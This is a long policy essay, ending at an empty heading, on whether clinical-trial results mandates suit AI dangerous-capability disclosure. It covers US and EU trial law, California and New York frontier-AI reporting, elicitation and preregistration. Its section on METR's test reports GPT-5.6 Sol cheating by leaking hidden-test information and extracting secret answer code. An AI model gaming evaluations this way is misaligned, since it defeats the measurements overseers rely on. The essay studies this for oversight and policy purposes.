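# Where the clinical trial disclosure analogy fails for AI dangerous-capability findings

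## What trial sponsors and AI developers must publish

A clinical trial is an experiment in which researchers assign volunteers to a drug, a device or a comparison treatment according to a written plan, then measure what happens to them. In the United States and the European Union, whoever runs such a trial usually has a legal duty, called a trial results mandate, to enter it in a public registry and publish the results there by a deadline, whatever they show. The mandate exists because the company that pays for a trial often owns the product being tested, and if it could choose which trials to publish, it would tend to choose those that make its product look good.

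Before releasing a large AI model, its developer conducts a dangerous-capability assessment. The developer tries to find out whether the model could give someone serious help with a catastrophe, such as making a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack, and whether it might escape its operators' control. The developer then describes some of this work in a model report, also called a system card, which comes out with the model. Some people who have looked at both medical and AI practices think AI should borrow medicine's disclosure rule, which has many detailed requirements.

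### The US trial results mandate

Congress created the mandate in 2007 in *FDAAA Title VIII*, the part of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act that expanded ClinicalTrials.gov, the National Library of Medicine's public registry of trials. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) published the detailed regulation, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission*, in 2016. The regulation is cited as 42 CFR Part 11, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has the current text under the same title (2016).

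Every trial has exactly one "responsible party". By default this is the sponsor, who is the holder of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) file that allows researchers to test an experimental product on people or, if there is no such file, whoever initiates and controls the trial. A sponsor may pass the duty to the lead scientist only if that scientist controls the data and has the right to publish them. The registry's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the law makes no distinction by type of sponsor or source of funds, so universities and charities have the same duties as drug companies.

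The duty covers "applicable" trials. For drugs, that means controlled studies of an FDA-regulated product with a U.S. connection: a site in the country, a product made there and exported for the study, or an FDA file number. A trial counts as controlled even if it has only one arm (a group of participants who get a particular treatment), as long as the researchers specified an outcome in advance. Phase 1 trials, the small early studies of safety and dose, are excluded.

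The responsible party must register the trial no later than 21 calendar days after the first participant enrols by giving informed consent. The entry describes the treatment, the number of arms, how researchers allocate people to them, who is not told the allocation, the planned size, the dates, and the eligibility rules. It must also list every primary and secondary outcome measure, and these fields do the most to prevent selective publication. Each is a prespecified outcome, meaning a measurement that the researchers fix in writing, with its method and time, before anyone sees the data. The primary outcome is the one to which the protocol (the trial's written plan) gives most weight, usually the one the researchers used to calculate how many participants they needed.

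Sponsors can therefore register a trial up to three weeks after it starts. Few trials will have outcome data worth looking at by then, so the entry still works as a dated record of what the researchers set out to measure. If a sponsor leaves out the outcomes, the statute, which CustomsMobile reprints, requires the NIH director to attach a public notice to the trial's entry stating that the responsible party failed to register them and that nobody disclosed them in the database before the trial.

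Results come later and in a fixed format. eCFR lists the fields, which a sponsor cannot replace with a narrative of its own.

| Part of the results entry | What the responsible party must supply |
|---|---|
| Participant flow | How many people started and how many finished, arm by arm |
| Baseline characteristics | Age, sex, any race and ethnicity data that the protocol called for, and any other starting measure that the main analysis uses |
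| Outcomes | For each measure: the metric, the time points, the data per arm, and a label (primary, secondary, other prespecified, or post hoc, meaning chosen afterwards) |
| Statistical analyses | Every planned test that the researchers ran, every analysis that the sponsor has already made public, and any that the FDA requested on a primary outcome, with a p-value or an estimate |
| Harms | All serious adverse events, other adverse events in more than 5 percent of any arm, and deaths from any cause |
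| Documents | The protocol and the statistical analysis plan, with the amendments that an ethics board approved |
| Agreements | Whether a contract restricts an outside lead scientist from discussing or publishing the results |

Under the second item of "Statistical analyses", a company that announces a favourable analysis in a press release before filing its results must also enter that analysis in the registry, alongside those planned in the protocol.

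Results are due one year after the primary completion date, the day researchers last examine or treat a participant to collect data on the primary outcome. The deadline applies even if the sponsor stops the trial early. It also applies to products that never reach the market, provided the trial's primary completion date was on or after 18 January 2017. Secondary outcomes that take longer to measure have a separate deadline, normally a year after their own last measurement. NIH posts the results within 30 days of receiving them.

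A sponsor can delay publishing results by certifying, before the year is up, that it is seeking, or may later seek, FDA approval. If the product is already approved for another use, the sponsor must have filed for approval of the new use or intend to file within a year. If the product has no approval, the sponsor need only intend to continue development and certify that it is seeking approval or may seek it "at a future date". In both cases, results are due 30 days after the FDA approves the use in question or the sponsor permanently withdraws its application. For a new use, an FDA letter ending the review without approval also starts the 30 days. Whatever the FDA does, results are due no later than two years after the certification.

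Suppose a company takes the last primary measurement for an unapproved drug on 1 March 2026. It must submit results by 1 March 2027. If it certifies on 1 February 2027 and the FDA has not decided two years later, it must submit them by 1 February 2029, nearly three years after the last measurement. It can ask the NIH director for an extension, more than once if necessary, but it has to give reasons and an expected submission date, and the director decides whether the reasons are good cause.

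The government can waive a requirement entirely only in "extraordinary circumstances" and on public health or national security grounds. NIH then notes the waiver on the trial's entry, and the health secretary has 30 days to explain it to Congress in writing. A responsible party that submits false or misleading information can face civil penalties and possibly criminal ones.

European law sets a similar deadline. Article 37 of Regulation 536/2014, reproduced on the British government's legislation site as *Start, End, Temporary Halt, and Early Termination of a Clinical Trial*, requires the sponsor to file a summary of results within one year of the trial's end in all the member states concerned, "irrespective of the outcome". *Summary of results*, guidance from CCMO, the Dutch authority for research on human subjects, adds that a second summary for laypeople is due at the same time, and that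 a sponsor may file later for scientific reasons stated in the protocol. According to the European Medicines Agency, the deadline is six months if the participants include children. The agency publishes both summaries as soon as they arrive, except for adult-only trials in its Category 1 (largely early-phase studies), where it waits until 30 months after the trial ends. European law is stricter on registration, since every trial should be in the database before it starts, as quoted in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials.

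### How testers look for dangerous capabilities

AI developers combine several methods, which differ mostly in what the tester counts.

Question sets are the simplest kind of test. The tester writes or borrows a list of questions with known answers, has the model answer them, and reports the share it got right, often alongside human specialists' score. In a biological assessment, the model might read a description of a failed laboratory procedure and have to identify which step went wrong. The list stays the same for each model, so the tester can compare scores.

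Agent tasks require the model to carry out actions rather than just answer questions. The tester gives it tools, such as a command line and files, and a goal that takes many steps, such as breaking into a practice network that the tester has built with known weaknesses. Software returns the result of each action to the model and lets it continue until it succeeds, stops, or reaches its limit on time or computing. The tester then counts the successful runs and may record how far the failed ones got.

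In expert probing, which the industry also calls red-teaming, specialists question the model to try to get dangerous help from it, choosing each question based on the last answer. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, describes the usual arrangement as a team of three to ten experts who judge the model against a fair comparator, such as a search engine or an unaided person. The result is largely a judgement, supported by examples.

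In a human uplift trial, testers randomly assign some participants to use the model and others to use, say, ordinary internet search, then set both groups the same task. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. These groups almost exactly match the definition of an arm in 42 CFR Part 11, a prespecified group of people who receive an intervention according to a protocol. But uplift trials fall outside the US mandate because the regulation requires a clinical trial to evaluate effects on biomedical or health-related outcomes, and success at planning a dangerous synthesis is not such an outcome.

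With all of these methods, testers have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do through better prompts, better tools, further training or more computing time. A model can fail a task on a first plain request and manage it after a skilled team has worked on it for a week. When a model report gives a negative finding, meaning that the capability did not appear, the developer has already decided how much elicitation was enough.

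### What a model report must contain

Two American states have passed laws on model reports. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025; its text is in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, whose revenue with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. The law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological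 or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The law obliges every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or at the moment it deploys a new model or a substantially modified one. For smaller developers the contents are product facts: release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use, and a way to get in touch. Large developers must add four summaries, covering

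- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their own published framework,
- the results of those assessments,
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and
- the other steps they took to follow the framework.

A system card that includes these items satisfies the law.

The Californian text is much shorter than the federal trial regulation. A trial sponsor must supply data for each arm and each outcome, and label post hoc outcomes as such. A large AI developer must summarise "the results". Under the Californian text, it may leave out the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the score, though the legislature encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. Like the trial mandate, the duty applies whatever the assessment found. Developers may also redact information for reasons that include trade secrets and public safety.

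The framework is the nearest thing in the AI laws to a trial protocol. A large developer must write and publish one that describes, among other things, the thresholds at which it would regard a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, how it assesses them, and how the results bear on the decision to deploy. It must then comply with the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. The content is up to the developer, so the assessments it later has to summarise depend on a plan it wrote itself. A trial sponsor also writes its own protocol, although a protocol covers one trial and a framework covers a company's models in general.

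The duty to publish also starts at a different point. A trial sponsor's deadline runs from the end of the measurements, whether or not anyone ever sells the drug. A Californian developer must publish only when it deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available for third parties to use. A model that stays inside the company needs no public report. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, by default every three months, and the state keeps it confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but that duty was removed, according to the California State Assembly's list of amendments.

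As amended, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is close to California's law. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amending law is Senate Bill S8828 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). In the Assembly's text of the amendment (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), the contents of the transparency report match California's item by item, including the four summaries for large developers.

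New York and California differ in the requirements surrounding the report. New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the subjects in the framework, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" those subjects. New York's developers must also keep a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, but it covers ownership, addresses and contact persons, not test results. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither state kept a requirement for outside audits.

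In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI models, which serve many purposes, can meet this duty by following a voluntary code of practice. They can also comply with the EU's AI Act in another way, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide to that law. The underlying rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The chapter on safety and security, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk". These providers commit to evaluating their models throughout the life cycle, and often must use methods at least as good as the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

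Signatories must also write a Safety and Security Model Report. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the report as detailing how the provider identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. The provider must give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, before placing the model on the market. California and New York, by contrast, require developers to publish their reports on their own websites.

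### The analogy as an argument

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, written by a physician, sets the two industries side by side in a table. Both make products with great benefits and severe risks, and developing one takes deep expertise and more than $100 million. For public databases, the table lists ClinicalTrials.gov for drugs and "Not a standard" for AI. For publishing results, it lists a mandatory publication strategy for medicine and voluntary papers for AI.

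The author also estimates that drug makers spend 50 to 90 percent of their research and development budgets on safety and quality, while AI companies spend a low single-digit percentage. Both figures are rough, because the drug range counts failed candidates as safety costs and the AI figure comes from unnamed people in the industry. The author does not draft a reporting law, but asks AI developers for much of what such a law would rely on: written protocols with endpoints, explicit hypotheses, sample sizes calculated in advance, and outside checks.

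California's legislators reached a similar conclusion without the medical comparison. They wrote in SB 53's findings that not every developer reports consistently and sufficiently, and that reporting should be mandatory, standardised and objective. The state's working group on AI policy, quoted by MultiState, called transparency and independent risk assessment essential to "align commercial incentives with public welfare".

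Put as premises, the argument for copying the trial rules runs like this:

1. In medicine, the party that tests a product often owns it and gains from a favourable result.
2. A legal duty to register trials in advance and to report their prespecified outcomes, whatever they show, limits selective publication by such parties.
3. AI developers are in the same position. They test their own models, gain from favourable results, and choose what to publish.
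4. So the same kind of mandate would limit selective publication of dangerous-capability findings.

An example shows the mechanism behind Premise 2. If a sponsor runs forty trials of a drug that does nothing, about one will favour the drug by luck at the usual statistical threshold. If the sponsor publishes only that one, doctors see a single successful trial. Registration exposes the omission, because the other thirty-nine trials have public entries and anyone can see that their results are missing. The list of registered outcomes does the same within a single trial, because anyone can see if a sponsor promised to measure survival but reported only a blood marker. The deadline stops the sponsor from waiting until interest has faded.

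A "favourable" result in premise 3 means something different for each group. A drug company hopes its trial will show an effect, while an AI developer hopes its assessment will show no dangerous capabilities, since a model without them is easier to release and needs fewer safeguards. Both have the same kind of financial interest in the result, and the physician writes that employees of AI labs have "obvious conflicts of interest" when they assess their own models. Developers also have similar room for selection, since they can choose which tests to run, which attempts at elicitation to count, and which results to put in the model report.

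Whether line 4 follows depends on why the rule works in medicine. At least five features of trials matter, and the wording of 42 CFR Part 11 shows how much the regulation relies on them.

Sponsors choose their outcome measures before the trial. The regulation defines an outcome measure as a prespecified measurement and has a separate label for measurements researchers add later. Without a list made before the trial, readers could not compare the results with what the sponsor planned to measure.

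Trial sponsors also file the protocol, the statistical plan and the amendments that an ethics board approved, so a reader can see how they meant to collect and analyse the data and where they changed the plan.

The tablet that patients take years after a trial is the one that was tested. The sponsor has to describe the treatment well enough to tell it apart from similar ones, which for a drug may include its dosage form, dose, frequency and duration. The physician notes that if the manufacturer modifies the tablet, the change calls for comprehensive new studies. So a result published a year after the last measurement, or nearly three, still applies to a product people use.

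Publishing clinical trial information does not endanger the public, since learning that a blood-pressure drug failed, for example, does not help anyone cause harm. Sponsors may redact personal details and commercial secrets from the protocol, and national security comes up only as one of the grounds for a rare waiver.

The registry is also backed by a regulator, the FDA, which decides whether a product may be sold based on test results it has required. This system is known as approval regulation. The reporting rules refer to that decision in several places. It determines when delayed results are due, and if the FDA asks for an extra analysis of a primary outcome before the results are submitted, the sponsor must publish that analysis too.

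## Prespecified outcomes and exploratory findings

The trial results mandate relies on sponsors knowing what they will measure before the first volunteer enrols. People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities often don't know this in advance, and much of their work would get worse if they had to commit to their measurements beforehand.

A study is confirmatory if researchers write down a hypothesis, a measurement and an analysis before they collect the data that could prove the hypothesis wrong. In an exploratory study, they search for something without knowing what form it will take, and what they see decides what they try next. Science needs both, but it is a problem when someone finds a result by exploring and reports it as if they had predicted it. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, use the word postdiction for a hypothesis that a researcher forms or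 improves after seeing the data. They warn that presenting postdictions as predictions hides uncertainty and produces more false positives, which are results that look like an effect but come from chance.

### Choosing the outcome afterwards

Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure twenty things about the patients who take it: blood pressure, cholesterol, days in hospital and so on. They compare each one with the control group at the 5% level, which means that they accept a 5% risk of calling a difference real when only luck produced it. Each test then has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing. If the twenty outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them correctly show nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

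1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

If a trial of a useless drug tests 20 independent outcomes, each has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result by fluke. About half of these flukes would make the drug look harmful, so the chance of at least one in the drug's favour is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. A sponsor who can pick the outcome afterwards therefore has that chance of announcing a success without falsifying any data. If the sponsor has to name one outcome at the start, the chance is 2.5%.

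| Independent outcomes tested | Chance of at least one false positive | Chance of at least one that favours the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 14 | 51% | 30% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |

Real outcomes are seldom independent. Patients whose blood pressure falls also tend to have fewer strokes, and the more closely the measurements move together, the lower these figures get. Researchers can also correct for the number of tests, for example by dividing the threshold by that number. With twenty tests, each then has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, and the overall risk falls back to just under 5%. But readers need the registered list to know how many tests to correct for.

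### What registration changed in medicine

It is harder to show how much this matters in real trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, gathered the large randomised trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded between 1970 and 2012. They found 55 trials that met their threshold for large (costing more than $500,000 a year), enrolled adults, and had a primary outcome related to cardiovascular risk, disease or death. They recomputed each trial's effect on its primary outcome and classed the trial as null if the 95% confidence interval included "no difference".

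Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, 2 did (8%). None of the earlier trials had an entry in ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all of the later ones did.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for why fewer of the later trials succeeded. Newer trials might have been harder to win because they compared the treatment with an effective drug instead of a placebo, but 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Industry support should make success more likely, and 23 of the 25 later trials had industry backing or free drugs, so industry support is unlikely to explain the decline. Researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, so unpublished failures can't explain much either. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved so much that new treatments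 had less to add. They also say that their design cannot show cause. Every early trial was unregistered and every late one was registered, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000.

Another reason for caution is that nearly half of the registered trials in Kaplan and Irvin's table received their first funding before 1997, the year Congress created the registry, so those researchers can only have registered partway through. Registering then still constrains them if they haven't seen the results, but it is a weaker commitment than registering at the start. The 8% is probably also low for large trials in general. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a later review of 120 very large trials, 33 (28%) had a significant primary result in favour of the treatment.

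In Kaplan and Irvin's study, 12 of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. This less quoted result is better evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing two eras. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards, nearly half of these trials could have claimed a success, not far from the 57% in the earlier period.

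Registering an outcome doesn't guarantee that anyone reports it. Outcome switching means publishing different outcomes from the ones promised without saying so. To measure how common this is, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each article with the protocol or registry entry dated before the trial began. One researcher coded each trial, a second checked the coding, and a senior clinician repeated the whole extraction. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard under which authors should report every prespecified outcome and explain any change.

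The 67 trials had 915 prespecified outcomes, or about 14 each. Authors correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes that they had not prespecified and did not declare as new, more than five per trial. The team found discrepancies serious enough to send the journal a correction letter for 58 of the 67 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

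Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's authors disclosed the change, since there are often good reasons to make one. Their study therefore measured undisclosed changes. They followed the same rule themselves, disclosing that they had added two outcomes at the end of their own study. They also cite a 2015 review of 27 similar studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy on the primary outcome was 31%. In the eight studies that looked at statistical significance, switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

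Someone still has to compare each article with its registry entry, which took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial.

### Looking for the most a model can do

A drug trial estimates how much better patients do on average with the drug than without it, whereas a dangerous-capability assessment usually tries to find the most a model can do. If a model gives serious help with a pathogen when asked in the right way, its failure to help most users offers little reassurance, because a determined group can keep trying until it finds the right way and then use it again.

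Let *m* be a method, meaning a combination of prompts, tools, further training and computing time, and let *s(m)* be the model's success rate at a task under that method. A test with a prespecified method *m₀* estimates only *s(m₀)*. The assessor wants the largest value of *s(m)* over all the methods an attacker might find, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The success rate under any single method is at most that maximum. If a tester sees the model fail because it misreads a tool's output, she should fix the tool and try again. Changing the treatment halfway through a drug trial would spoil the comparison, but such changes are a large part of elicitation.

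The risk of a false positive also differs. When a drug trial finds a benefit on only one of twenty outcomes, the other nineteen results are a reason to doubt it. But a model that breaks into a practice network on the twentieth prompt, after nineteen failures, can break into that network. The earlier failures are not a reason to doubt this, because software recorded the break-in.

A tester can take the best of many attempts at face value only if she can check the success directly. With a noisy score, the best result may be partly luck. A model that knows nothing and guesses on a test of 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, give or take four or five. If a tester tries twenty prompts and reports the best score, she should expect about 33, and the extra eight points are luck. She can guard against this by rerunning the winning prompt on questions she hasn't used, which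 is a small confirmatory test at the end of an exploratory one.

Trying many outcomes gives a drug company more chances of a result it likes, while trying many methods gives an AI developer more chances of a result it dislikes. Holding drug sponsors to the outcomes they named in advance therefore protects the public. If AI developers had to stick to the methods they named in advance, a developer that preferred to find nothing could register a few weak methods, run them faithfully, and truthfully report no findings.

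### The early-phase exemption

Phase 1 trials, which the US mandate exempts, are the part of drug development most like this kind of search. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation*, researchers use them to study how the body handles a new drug, what side effects appear as the dose rises and, if possible, whether there are early signs of effectiveness. The results from one group of volunteers affect what the next group receives. The device rules in eCFR similarly exempt small feasibility trials and prototype tests meant mainly to show whether the device works at all, rather than whether it improves health.

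Similarly, in the trials that the mandate does cover, the regulation's definition of a secondary outcome excludes any measure that the protocol labels exploratory. So sponsors can look at whatever else they like, provided they don't present it as something they had promised to test.

The American exemption for phase 1 trials does not justify exempting capability tests altogether. European law may let sponsors delay publishing early-phase results, but it still requires them to publish. In medicine, phase 1 also leads to larger confirmatory trials, which the US mandate covers and which normally come before the drug goes on sale. AI developers usually have no such later stage. The exploratory assessment is often the last test before release, and the decision to release depends on it. The exemption is a good precedent for letting testers choose their methods as they go, but not for letting developers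 keep the results to themselves.

### A trial that fits the medical rules

Some capability tests, such as human uplift trials, estimate an average, as drug trials do, rather than search for a maximum. A clinical statistician would find nearly everything about uplift trials familiar. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift trial run in a physical laboratory.

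In the summer of 2025, a research team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used harmless materials and deliberately gave no instructions on how to do the tasks. It randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

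The team registered the primary outcome before the participants started. It was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that AI helped on this outcome. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62, P = 0.759).

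Other results from the trial could support a stronger claim that AI helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, with a P value of 0.059. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the P value was 0.025, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues also fitted a post hoc statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in people's skill. Under this model, AI makes success in a typical task of this kind an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1.

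Without a registered primary outcome, Hong and colleagues could have led with the cell culture result (P = 0.025), and readers could not have known that it was one of several. As it is, they call the pooled estimate post hoc, and readers can see that cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes. If AI made no difference to any of the four, and they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold would be about 19%. Hong and colleagues did not correct for this because each task tests a separate skill. That choice is defensible, but the cell culture result would not meet the threshold of 0.0125 that a simple correction would set. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)*, a proposed standard for such trials, recommends a threshold of 0.005 for claiming a new causal effect.

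The same standard shows that a registered outcome can also specify what "uplift" means. It reports that RAND, a research organisation, uses the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to what bad actors might do. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. Two developers could therefore both report "low uplift" and mean different things.

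Hong and colleagues also changed their plan several times, and they recorded and published the changes. On the second day, they relaxed the pipetting test that people had to pass before moving on, because too few were passing. After the study ended, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success to a fifth of the original figure, having decided that the materials they handed out made the original target unrealistic. They also replaced the planned statistical test, which is unreliable when successes are rare. Lowering the threshold after the final session resembles what registration is meant to prevent, but they did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have known which group the change would help.

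Prespecification could not make the trial more informative. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% on the core tasks. The actual rates were around 6%, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is therefore compatible with AI lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. The post-hoc estimate uses far more of the data and has a narrower interval with the same upper limit, so someone judging the risk would probably learn more from it. Because the trial was registered, they can use the estimate knowing how the researchers arrived at it.

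A trial like this could be reported in the federal results format with almost no changes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, partly funded the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. Company-funded drug trials raise the same worry about funder influence, and registration helps here for the same reason.

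### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 the nonprofit research group METR (2026) tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do on its own. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it estimates the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and records how often it finishes each one. Task length is the time a person would need, so a ten-hour horizon does not show how long the model itself keeps running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR tracks the time horizon because a model that can do long technical tasks alone might be able to automate AI research.

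GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted secret source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same software setup. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

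| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What this assumes about those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done about as well as on its honest runs at similar tasks |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | The model could have solved the task honestly, or cheating is as good as solving it |

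The last column is an interpretation, not METR's wording, but each way of scoring requires a similar interpretation. The three estimates come from the same model and runs, and the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Under the standard rule, Transformer puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, the model is far ahead of both. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a single estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

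METR published all three numbers and said that it considered none of them a robust measurement. It based its judgement instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. That may well be right, but in trial terms the primary measurement had failed, and some of the evidence used in its place came from the company that made the product. Readers know this only because METR told them. A developer that had to summarise "the results" of such a test, as California requires, could truthfully give any one of the three numbers.

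### Scoring rules for a search

Exploratory testers can't fix their methods in advance, but they can fix how they will score the results, and there is a good case that they need to do this more than drug researchers do. An ordinary trial has other safeguards, including a fixed treatment, sample and analysis. In exploratory testing, the prompts, tools and computing time can all change from day to day, so the scoring rule may be the only thing that stays fixed. If it changes too, testers can interpret almost any set of runs as showing either that a model has a capability or that it lacks one.

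A maximum is also much more sensitive to a single error than an average. If Hong and colleagues had wrongly passed one more person in the AI group, the completion rate would have risen by 1.3 percentage points, from 4 in 77 to 5 in 77. If a tester makes 200 attempts at a dangerous task and 199 fail, the finding depends entirely on whether the remaining attempt really succeeded. A time horizon isn't a maximum, but it has some of the same weakness, because the estimate for a strong model depends heavily on a few long tasks. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of those tasks.

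Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem because patients drop out. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions. The team had decided in writing that its main analysis would include everyone, counting dropouts as failures, and that a second would cover only those who attended regularly. An independent committee of three decided who qualified without knowing who was in which group. For cell culture, the choice between the two analyses moved the P value from 0.059 to 0.025, so it mattered that the team had made it beforehand. A cheating run raises much the same question as a dropout, which is how to count an attempt that didn't go the way the test assumed. METR had a standing rule for this, so readers know that 11.3 hours is the figure to compare with earlier models. AI testers could also copy the committee by asking people who haven't seen the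 effect on the final estimate to decide which runs were cheating.

A tester can write down a general definition of cheating like METR's beforehand, and decide what to do with runs that meet it, even though she can't foresee everything a model will do. She couldn't have listed GPT-5.6 Sol's particular exploits, for example. Some disputes would remain, especially as METR thinks that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats.

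A tester can also choose the wrong scoring rule in advance. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether a model can do honest software work. But a model that digs out hidden source code has shown an ability relevant to cyberattacks, and it scores zero under the standard rule. That rule also gives the lowest of the three figures, which is the one a developer would prefer. A preset rule should therefore name the main figure and commit the tester to publishing the alternatives, as METR did, whenever they change the answer much. A developer could also set a rule in advance that defines success so demandingly that no model would ever meet it. If the rule is public before the tests, outsiders can at least object to it before anyone knows whom it favours.

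Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want publishing venues for AI research to require preregistration. They note that researchers who have tried it elsewhere recommend it on balance, despite more stress and longer projects. For most capability tests, the scoring rule is the natural thing to preregister, along with a statement that the methods will change.

Testers will sometimes have to change the scoring rule as well. Hong and colleagues could lower the virus threshold after the study because they did not yet know which group the change would help. But a tester watching a model at work sees each result as it comes in, so she knows the effect of any change she makes to the rule. She can still declare the change, as Goldacre and colleagues ask of trial authors, and publish scores under both the old rule and the new one.

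## What a negative finding shows

A tester can set her scoring rule in advance, declare every change to it, and still find no dangerous capabilities because she didn't look very hard. This is the most worrying error when testers would rather not find any, and the requirement to report trial results does little to catch it.

Unlike a drug sponsor, which benefits from finding an effect and may search too widely for one, an AI developer benefits from finding no danger and may search too little. The easiest way to get a negative finding is to use fewer attempts, plainer prompts or fewer tools than an attacker would. Prespecifying outcomes doesn't prevent this, since a developer can register a weak search and carry it out as promised.

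Developers also have reasons to search hard. A company whose model helped with an attack could face lawsuits and lose customers, so it would want to know about the danger beforehand. But readers can't tell from a negative finding alone whether the search took an afternoon or three months.

### When a careless study helps the sponsor

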